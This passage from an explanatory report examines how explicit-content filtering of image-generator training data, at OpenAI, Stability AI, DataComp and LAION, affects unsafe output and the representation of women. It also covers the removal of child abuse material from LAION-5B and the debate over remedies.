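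"Adversarial" may also suggest more trickery than these prompts involved. A large share came from sites such as CivitAI, where people share generated pictures, and Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge that those prompts reflect real user behaviour. According to research cited in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, 73% of the pictures on CivitAI were NSFW in April 2024. Contamination could therefore be "invisible to benign users", as Friedrich and colleagues found, and still have a large effect on what people generate.

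### Unsafe output without unsafe training pictures

Even with no flagged pictures in the training set, 16.6% of the generator's output was unsafe. LlavaGuard, which labelled the collection, could have missed many unsafe pictures. To test this, the researchers kept only the pictures that all four detectors labelled safe, which removed another 14.7% of the clean set. Unsafe output fell to 13.6%. Some of that small drop may be due to chance, since clean generators varied by several points from one training run to the next.

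In the paper's first version, Friedrich and colleagues blamed the remainder on the text encoder, which might have learned unsafe associations from web text. They also trained generators on the clean set with two other encoders. The rate was 14.7% with an ordinary CLIP encoder and 9.6% with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to unlearn unsafe concepts. Comparing these two gives the fairest measure of the safety training's effect, because they share a design. Unsafe pictures in the training set still raised the rate by 3.4 points with SafeCLIP, so a safer encoder doesn't replace filtering.

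A later test made the researchers revise their explanation. They found the direction in the encoder's numbers that best separated unsafe prompts from harmless ones and removed it, but the rate did not fall. They now think the generator itself combines things it learned from harmless pictures, as it might combine a swimmer's bare skin with a bedroom. Their test rules out only the simplest way an encoder could carry unsafe meaning, so the encoder may still contribute.

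*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) independently supports the idea that image generators can combine concepts they learned separately. The researchers trained generators with and without pictures of children, then tested whether the filtered ones could still draw a child wearing glasses, a harmless stand-in for abuse material. Filtering made this harder but did not prevent it. The best detection method they tried found 94% of the pictures of children, so some remained in the training data. They also showed that later training can restore a generator's ability to draw a subject even after perfect filtering.

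Some of the remainder may not be unsafe. When the clean generator was a quarter of the way through training, LlavaGuard judged about 30% of its pictures unsafe, twice the final rate. The generator can't have learned more about nudity or violence by then than by the end, so the higher rate probably comes from mangled bodies that LlavaGuard mistook for injuries or nudity. Friedrich and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper that LlavaGuard can flag pictures because they are damaged. In Panchal and colleagues' test, it also flagged a quarter of the harmless pictures in a set of difficult cases. People could check a few hundred of the clean generator's flagged pictures to see how many are unsafe.

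The researchers also trained a generator on 1.5 million real photographs from the web, after removing those that LlavaGuard flagged. It produced unsafe images 23.1% of the time, more often than the clean generator trained on synthetic pictures. Real photographs could make the output more realistic and so more likely to be flagged by the detector, or they could show more bare skin. The set of photographs was also much smaller and covered different subjects.

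The experiment did not include a matching generator trained on real photographs with the unsafe ones left in, so it measures only the effect of unsafe synthetic pictures. Explicit photographs from the web might add more or less than 4 points; nobody knows. The photographs came from the already filtered MONET dataset, so a raw web scrape could also give a different result.

Filtering did not measurably reduce image quality. On a standard score that compares generated pictures with real ones, where lower is better, the generator trained on the filtered collection got 28.1 and the one trained on the original collection got 27.9. But the captions for that test described everyday scenes, and an overall score can miss a change in one kind of picture. When Creţu and colleagues filtered out children, for instance, their generators were less able to produce young women in response to the prompt "woman".

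### Later tuning on safe pictures

Developers usually tune a generator after its main training, often on a small set of attractive pictures. Friedrich and colleagues did this with about 3,100 pictures that all four detectors classified as safe. The share of unsafe output rose for all seven generators, by 4.0 to 9.6 percentage points. For the clean generator it rose 8.7 points, from 16.6% to 25.3%, which is twice what the original collection's unsafe pictures had added. Filtering still helped after the tuning, but the gap between the full-size generators trained with 0% and 9.6% unsafe pictures shrank from 9.8 points to 6.9.

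The researchers suggest that tuning makes the generator more capable and its pictures more realistic, and so also makes it better at drawing unsafe things. That would help to explain a trend they found in 17 open models released between October 2022 and early 2026, in which the share of unsafe output rose by about 6 percentage points a year. The tuning experiment shows that this share can rise without any more unsafe pictures in the training data, so the trend doesn't necessarily mean that the data got worse. Nudity in the output stayed roughly flat over the period while self-harm rose steeply, perhaps because developers filtered for nudity and little else.

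Other researchers have found that harmless tuning can undo another kind of safety measure, in which a developer edits a finished model to stop it from drawing something. *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025) reports a small test of Stable Diffusion 1.4 in which an edit cut the number of unsafe pictures from 10 to 2, and tuning then raised it to 11. *SPQR* (2025) describes similar failures with several editing methods.

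Tuning can also make a model safer if that is its purpose. Black Forest Labs (2026) says its targeted tuning reduced vulnerabilities by 77 to 98% before release. This is a company's account of its own product, but it doesn't conflict with the experiment, because the tuning pictures there were chosen for their looks.

An experiment on text suggests that removing all unsafe data might make such corrections harder. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus increasing amounts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts, up to 25% of the total. More 4chan text made the models more toxic, but they also learned to represent toxicity more distinctly. After the researchers steered the models away from toxicity, those trained with some 4chan text were less toxic than those trained with none. Nobody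 seems to have repeated the experiment with images. Even if the result held for images, it would be a poor reason to keep photographs of women who never agreed to be in a training set.

### Why ordinary prompts looked safe

When given harmless prompts, all seven generators produced unsafe pictures between 0.5% and 1.5% of the time, with no sign that contamination made a difference. Yet Ghosh and Caliskan, Dinkar and colleagues, and others got sexualised pictures from prompts that asked for nothing sexual. Several differences between the tests could explain the conflicting results.

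LlavaGuard classified images as either safe or unsafe, while Dinkar and colleagues' raters used a scale and gave the safest rating only 55.9% of the time. A woman in a low-cut top would usually count as safe under LlavaGuard's rules, so a generator could show every woman in revealing clothes and still score well.

Earlier tests also used different prompts, which asked for pictures of people and often mentioned a woman, while *No Safe Dose* gives a single total for its 1,000 harmless prompts. If one picture in five showed a woman and 5% of those were sexualised, they would make up only 1% of all pictures. The test was also so small that a doubling from 1% to 2% would have meant 20 sexualised pictures instead of 10, a difference not quite large enough to rule out chance.

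The results for the adversarial prompts aren't split by gender either. Other researchers can get the generated pictures on request, and about 510 from the clean generator and 770 from the one trained on the original collection count as nudity or sexual content. A few people could label these by gender in a day or two. They would have to exclude pictures from prompts that specify a woman or a man, or they would mostly be measuring what the prompts asked for.

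The captions may be the most important difference. The synthetic pictures had detailed captions, many of them written or rewritten by a language model, so an explicit picture probably had an explicit caption. A generator trained on such pairs learns to draw nudity when a prompt mentions it. In LAION-400M, explicit pictures often had captions with ordinary words like "mom" or "nun", so a generator could learn to draw nudity in response to those words. The real photographs in *No Safe Dose* also had new captions, so none of its generators learned from the kind of alt text that worried Birhane and colleagues. Training two generators on the same web photographs, one with the original alt text and one with rewritten captions, would show how much of the sexualisation comes from the alt text.

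## Filtering and removal in practice, and what they do to images of women

By 2022, OpenAI and Stability AI were both removing explicit images from their training data, but their filters also removed many harmless ones. OpenAI found that its filter had removed captions containing "woman" at more than twice the rate of captions containing "man".

### OpenAI's filter for DALL-E 2

OpenAI trained DALL-E 2 on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the internet. In mid-2022, it described how it had built classifiers to remove sexual and violent pictures from this training data. Its staff defined each category and collected a few hundred examples and counterexamples. To improve the classifiers, people then labelled pictures that a classifier had flagged, which exposed its false positives, and pictures that resembled the ones it tended to miss, which exposed its false negatives.

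OpenAI chose thresholds that would catch nearly all the sexual and violent pictures, even if they also removed many harmless ones. It reasoned that a developer can always teach a model more later, but that making it forget is much harder. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and OpenAI acknowledges that most of the removed pictures did not break its content rules.

To test the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data. The filtered copy generally produced less explicit material when asked for it. But it also produced almost only men for the prompt "a ceo", while men were a smaller majority in the unfiltered copy's images.

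OpenAI then compared the captions before and after filtering and found that "woman" had become 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent. Both figures are above 5%, as expected, because sexual and violent pictures usually show people. The violence filter may well have removed more men than women. If so, the gap would be wider for the sexual filter alone.

The filter left 86 of every 100 captions with "woman" and 94 of every 100 with "man", so the ratio of women to men fell by about 9%. That seems too small to explain a change from "more men" to "almost only men" in the "ceo" pictures. The generator may have exaggerated the imbalance, or the filter may have removed an unusually large share of the images of women in business dress. OpenAI published no counts for the "ceo" pictures, so the change may also have been smaller than its description suggests.

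### Why the filter removes more women

OpenAI suggests two causes. Women may appear in sexualised pictures more often than men, and the classifiers may be biased against pictures of women. An example with partly invented numbers shows how the two combine.

Suppose a dataset has a million pictures of women, 0.8% of them explicit, and a million pictures of men, 0.2% of them explicit. A detector catches 90% of the explicit pictures in both groups. It also wrongly flags 5.12% of the non-explicit pictures of women and 0.80% of those of men, the false-positive rates that Leu and colleagues measured for LAION's detector on everyday scenes.

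| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit pictures | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Explicit pictures removed | 7,200 | 1,800 |
| Harmless pictures removed | 50,790 | 7,984 |
| Total removed | 57,990 (5.8%) | 9,784 (1.0%) |

This detector removes about 48,000 more pictures of women than of men, whereas a perfect one would remove 6,000 more. Harmless pictures make up almost nine tenths of the 48,000. Because explicit pictures are so rare, the detector's errors add far more to the gap than the real imbalance between women and men in explicit pictures. OpenAI's filtering probably had a similar effect, since most of what it removed was harmless.

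The filter also changes which kinds of pictures of women remain. It is most likely to remove pictures of swimmers and dancers, and medical photographs such as the one of a breast examination that three companies' tools flagged in The Guardian's test. A developer who wants a generator to stop undressing women may accept losing pictures of swimmers, but the generator will then be trained on fewer images of women doing ordinary things.

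### Reweighting

OpenAI's remedy was to give some of the remaining pictures more weight during training. Its example is a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes half of the cats and three quarters of the dogs, cats make up two thirds of what is left. Counting every remaining dog twice restores the balance.

To avoid listing every affected group by hand, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset. It gave each picture $x$ the weight

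$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid x)}{P(\text{filtered} \mid x)}$$

A picture with an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered data gets a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4. With these weights, the losses for the two words shrank from 14% and 6% to 1% and −1% (a slight gain). OpenAI's post swaps "woman" and "man" at this point, so it isn't certain which word gained, but the gap nearly closed either way.

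Reweighting repeats pictures that passed the filter but can't restore the variety of the removed ones. The formula also gives the most weight to pictures that resemble those removed, which among pictures of women could be the most suggestive ones the filter let through. OpenAI used a weak classifier so that it would respond to broad categories and not relearn the filter, which should limit this problem. But OpenAI checked the result by counting words, which doesn't show what the women in the pictures were wearing.

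### A looser filter for DALL-E 3

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexual images. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), it did this to increase the training data and to reduce the bias against generating women, who had been over-represented in the images the old filter removed.

OpenAI also checked DALL-E 3's output. An early version sometimes produced suggestive pictures that nobody had asked for, especially of women. One prompt that could lead to such a picture described two men chasing a woman. In the released version, when a classifier flags a picture as racy, the system generates another and steers it away from the flagged content. On prompts chosen to provoke such pictures, the rate fell to 0.7%, but OpenAI gives no starting rate.

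On one of OpenAI's tests, the output classifier caught 88.1% of the racy pictures and wrongly flagged 10.4% of the others. OpenAI had used a Microsoft service to clean up the classifier's training labels, so the classifier could have learned to rate women as racier than men, as Microsoft's tool did in The Guardian's test. OpenAI checked 1,024 pictures by hand to choose a threshold for the labels, but it does not report separate error rates for women and men.

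By default, DALL-E 3 generated people who were disproportionately white, young and female. A generator can therefore produce many images of women even after its makers have filtered the training data, so the number of women in its output does not reliably indicate what a filter removed.

### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1

Stability AI used a much stricter cut-off for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. According to its *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*, the company trained the model on LAION-5B pictures filtered with LAION's detector at a score of 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. The filter therefore dropped many pictures that the detector rated as probably harmless.

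Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, told users that the company had to stop people from generating either children or pornography, because a model that could generate both could combine them (Fortune, 2022). The company chose to remove the pornography. Some users objected, and The Decoder quotes a moderator of an online group called Unstable Diffusion, who argued that nothing stops an artist's brush from drawing what the artist wants. Mostaque replied that users could train the model further on explicit pictures themselves, and that no critic had given a good reason to release a model with both kinds of picture.

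In *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), Stability AI conceded that the filter used on Stable Diffusion 2.0's training data had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset" and that users had to work harder to generate people. The company released version 2.1 only weeks after 2.0 to correct this.

Stability AI trained version 2.0 further with the cut-off raised from 0.1 to 0.98, so the filter removed only pictures that the detector rated as almost certainly explicit. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card* lists 220,000 extra steps at 0.98 for one version. A higher-resolution version got 55,000 more steps at 0.1 and then 155,000 at 0.98.

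Stability AI says the looser filter still removed adult content and had fewer false positives. The claim about false positives is almost certainly true, but a cut-off of 0.98 must also have let in some explicit pictures that 0.1 would have kept out. The announcement gives no figures for false positives or for explicit pictures the filter missed.

It also doesn't report how many of the people lost through filtering were women. LAION's detector had the widest gender gap of the three that Leu and colleagues tested, so women were probably a large majority of the people whose images it wrongly removed.

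### DataComp

Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) used the same strict cut-off a few months later in *DataComp*. They tried several thresholds for their retrained version of LAION's detector on 40,000 random pictures from the web.

| Threshold | Pictures flagged |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14.4% |
| 0.2 | 9.1% |
| 0.3 | 7.2% |
| Google's SafeSearch, for comparison | 3.5% |

Gadre and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.1. Even if Google's tool had classified every picture correctly, about three quarters of the flags at that threshold would be wrong. If the true share of explicit pictures was under 0.6%, as the *mOSCAR* samples suggested for another web scrape, more than 95% of the flags would be wrong. The false-positive rates that Gadre and colleagues report beside these figures are too low to match them, so they may have defined the rate in an unusual way.

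Gadre and colleagues also ran a language tool on the captions and dropped any pair that scored above 0.1 for one of seven categories, including threats, insults and explicit sexual language. Together, the two filters removed about 19% of the 16.8 billion pairs. They don't break these removals down by gender. If the retrained detector kept a gender gap similar to the original's, the image filter removed tens of millions more harmless pictures of women than of men.

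### What developers have disclosed since

*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (January 2026) observes that developers have since become cautious about disclosing their training data, possibly because of the criticism that LAION and its users received. It notes that the makers of Stable Diffusion named LAION's datasets for early versions, while the 2024 model card for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large mentions only "synthetic data and filtered publicly available data".

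In 2025 and 2026, the MONET team published counts for its dataset's safety filters, while Freepik, Black Forest Labs and xAI published less information about theirs. None of the four seems to have reported how many images of women and of men a filter removed. OpenAI did so in 2022 by counting words in captions, and any company that keeps its captions could repeat that count in minutes.

### Women and the CLIP filter

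Filters that don't target sexual content can also change who appears in a dataset. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong et al., 2024) examined CLIP filtering in DataComp. This filtering came after the explicit-content filter, so the study can't show how the explicit-content filter affected images of women.

The researchers applied the CLIP filter to 12.8 million pairs and kept the best-matching 30%. In a sample of 100,000 pictures, Amazon's face software found about 11,000 with exactly one face. Pictures of men outnumbered pictures of women by 42.1% before the filter and by 63.9% after it, so women's share fell from about 41% to 38%. A second method of estimating gender also showed that pictures of women passed the filter less often than pictures of men, at 25% against 28%.

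Among the youngest people, girls passed the filter more often than boys, but above the age of 20, women passed less often than men, and older women had especially low pass rates. The filter tended to remove more of the groups that were already scarce, which the researchers call "exclusion amplification".

Captions show a different pattern. Those with "woman" or "women" passed 61% of the time, twice the overall rate. Most pictures of women probably have captions that use neither word, so this is consistent with the result for faces. Captions with words for Asian or Latin American people passed more often if they also mentioned women than if they mentioned men, which the researchers link to the sexualisation of these women in American media.

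Captions with words such as "lesbian", "gay", "bisexual" and "transgender" passed the CLIP filter much less often than captions with other identity words. CLIP was not designed to detect offensive language, but it filtered out captions with these words much as hate-speech filters do. The cause could be CLIP itself or the websites that use the words, and the study does not show which.

The researchers also looked for sexual text that had survived both filters. Among about 400,000 pairs, they found 211 with explicit captions, of which 11 (5%) passed the CLIP filter, well below the usual 30%. One possible reason is that the image filter had already removed most of the explicit pictures, leaving many of these captions paired with harmless images that they matched badly.

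Scaling up from the 11 captions to all 12.8 billion pairs gives an estimate of 250,000 to 450,000 explicit captions that passed both filters. The study presents this as a 95% range, but it is too narrow for an estimate based on only 11 cases. The true number could be half the central estimate or nearly twice it.

### Women and the beauty filter

LAION also made software that scores pictures for beauty, and Stability AI used it together with the explicit-content filter. *The Algorithmic Gaze* audited about 1.2 billion English-captioned LAION-5B pictures that scored at least 4.5, and compared them with the roughly 625,000 that scored 6.5 or more.

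Captions that mentioned women were more likely than average to be in the top group, and captions that mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely. "Woman" or "women" appeared in 15,706 captions in that group, "gay" in 102, "lesbian" in 20, "transgender" in 9, "bisexual" in 2 and "non-binary" in none.

The beauty filter favours images of women, at least when women are identified by caption, while the explicit-content filter removes them. These effects may not cancel out, because they concern different pictures. Together they could leave a dataset with many posed portraits of attractive women and few pictures of women swimming or giving birth. This is speculation, because nobody has counted the women in a single dataset before and after each filtering step. The audit also tested the beauty filter at a cut-off of 6.5, whereas the model card for Stable Diffusion 2.0 gives 4.5.

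The audit's researchers conclude that the software reproduces the "male gaze" of Western art. But in their own figures, only 3 of the 1,923 nude paintings in WikiArt scored 6.5 or more, compared with 693 of 14,112 portraits. At least in paintings, nudity doesn't seem to be why the software gives high scores to pictures of women.

### Child abuse material in LAION-5B

In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported that LAION-5B contained links to suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM). David Thiel was chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse. The Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* refers to hundreds of known images. Including likely cases, the total was 1,008 links, or about one in every 5.8 million links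 in the dataset.

LAION withdrew its datasets on 19 December. In its notice, LAION (2023) said that it had filtered for illegal content before release. It added, after talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, that European law required the immediate deletion of such data. LAION later complained that it had learned of the findings from the press a day before they came out, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months.

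The cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, came out on 30 August 2024. LAION (2024) compared its records with lists from Thiel and from child-protection organisations in Britain and Canada, so its staff never had to open the pictures. It removed 2,236 links, including Stanford's 1,008. This is an upper limit for the known material, because many of the links were probably dead, but it does not cover material that the organisations had never seen. About 5.5 billion pairs remained.

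LAION concluded that filters alone can't guarantee that a web-scale dataset is free of such material, and advised others to use the organisations' lists. Those lists cover images of children, and LAION describes no similar check for sexual pictures of adult women posted without their consent, which are much harder to identify.

The new release did not change the copies that people already had. Thiel told the news site 404 Media, in a report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had the illegal material unless they had taken extraordinary measures. LAION urged laboratories to switch to the new version, but it cannot delete files from their computers.

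Trained models are even harder to correct. A model consists of billions of numbers, and each training picture has slightly changed many of them, so no one can delete a picture from the model as they could from a list. The sure way to remove a picture's influence is to train the model again without it, which is expensive and doesn't affect copies of the old model on other people's computers.

Stanford had recommended that developers stop distributing models trained on LAION-5B "where feasible". ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Thiel praised the cleaned dataset and said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models". The day before the cleaned dataset's release, the company Runway removed an old version of Stable Diffusion from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back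 Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) identifies the version as 1.5. Runway called this a planned retirement of models it no longer maintained. By then the model had been available for almost two years.

### The dispute over remedies

People who agree that these datasets have a problem disagree about how to fix it. Five remedies come up repeatedly, and a developer could combine several.

OpenAI argues for filtering before training because what a model has learned is hard to remove. Filtering is also the only safeguard that stays in place when people download a model and run it themselves, at least until they train it further. In Friedrich and colleagues' experiments, cleaner data led to less unsafe output. The main objection is that filtering also removes harmless pictures of women. That is a good reason to filter more carefully, using a higher threshold and checking the pictures of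 women by hand, but not to leave the pornography in.

Stability AI filtered a large part of LAION-5B, and DataComp's makers filtered almost three times as many pictures. Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025), in *SafeR-CLIP*, nevertheless call such filtering "computationally infeasible" for a dataset as large as LAION-5B. Their objection is stronger against slow detectors, or against retraining an old model whenever the filter improves. They prefer to alter the finished model, though they report that an earlier method of this kind, Safe-CLIP, lowered CLIP's accuracy on standard recognition tests by 22%, and that theirs recovers up to 8%.

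A company that checks its model's output can correct a bad filter the same day, and each mistake denies a user one picture. Checking output is probably the quickest way to protect women whom users try to undress in images, as X's restrictions on Grok suggested. But it works only while the company runs the model itself, and it does nothing for women who object to having their pictures in the training data.

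The 2023 essay *Sex workers rights and AI* argues that researchers tend to treat pornography in datasets as something upsetting to see, and rarely consider the performers. A model trained on a performer's pictures can produce custom pornography that competes with her own work, and the seller almost certainly pays her nothing. It can also show her in acts she would never agree to. Seeking performers' consent would address this objection directly. The essay also points out that the debate about deepfakes concerns the person whose face is used and leaves out the person whose body it is pasted onto.

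Filtering would keep performers' pictures out of the training data without asking the performers, some of whom might prefer to license their pictures for a fee. Nobody can ask the people in billions of pictures, most of whom the captions don't name, but that is as much an argument for smaller datasets as for doing without consent. A more serious limitation is that consent wouldn't fix the imbalance, because a dataset in which everyone had agreed to take part could still show women mainly in underwear.

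Thiel argued for restricting or withdrawing the datasets, saying that a scrape of the entire internet "should have been confined to a research operation, if anything". Withdrawal stops new downloads, and the law all but requires it for illegal material. But it doesn't remove copies people already have, and it also shuts out auditors. For eight months after December 2023, researchers had no official copy of LAION-5B to examine, and they have none of Tiny Images today.

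LAION replies that Stanford could find the material only because the dataset was open. This is a strong point, because if developers face consequences only for the contents of public datasets, they have a good reason to publish nothing. But openness also let anyone train a generator on the pictures, which auditing doesn't require.

The last position is to keep legal explicit images available for research. Detectors have to learn from examples, and researchers such as Leu and colleagues need explicit pictures to measure what a detector misses. Re-LAION-5B is a compromise that comes in two versions. One leaves out 176 million image-text pairs, including most of the explicit pictures, and the other leaves out 65 million. Researchers must state their affiliation and accept conditions to get either version.

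Restricted access reduces misuse, but the women in the pictures still haven't agreed to their use. Building a detector may not require so many pictures. OpenAI started with a few hundred examples of each category and added more where its classifiers made mistakes. Performers who had agreed and been paid could supply a few thousand pictures for training and testing detectors. The cost would be manageable at that scale, though impossible for billions of pictures.
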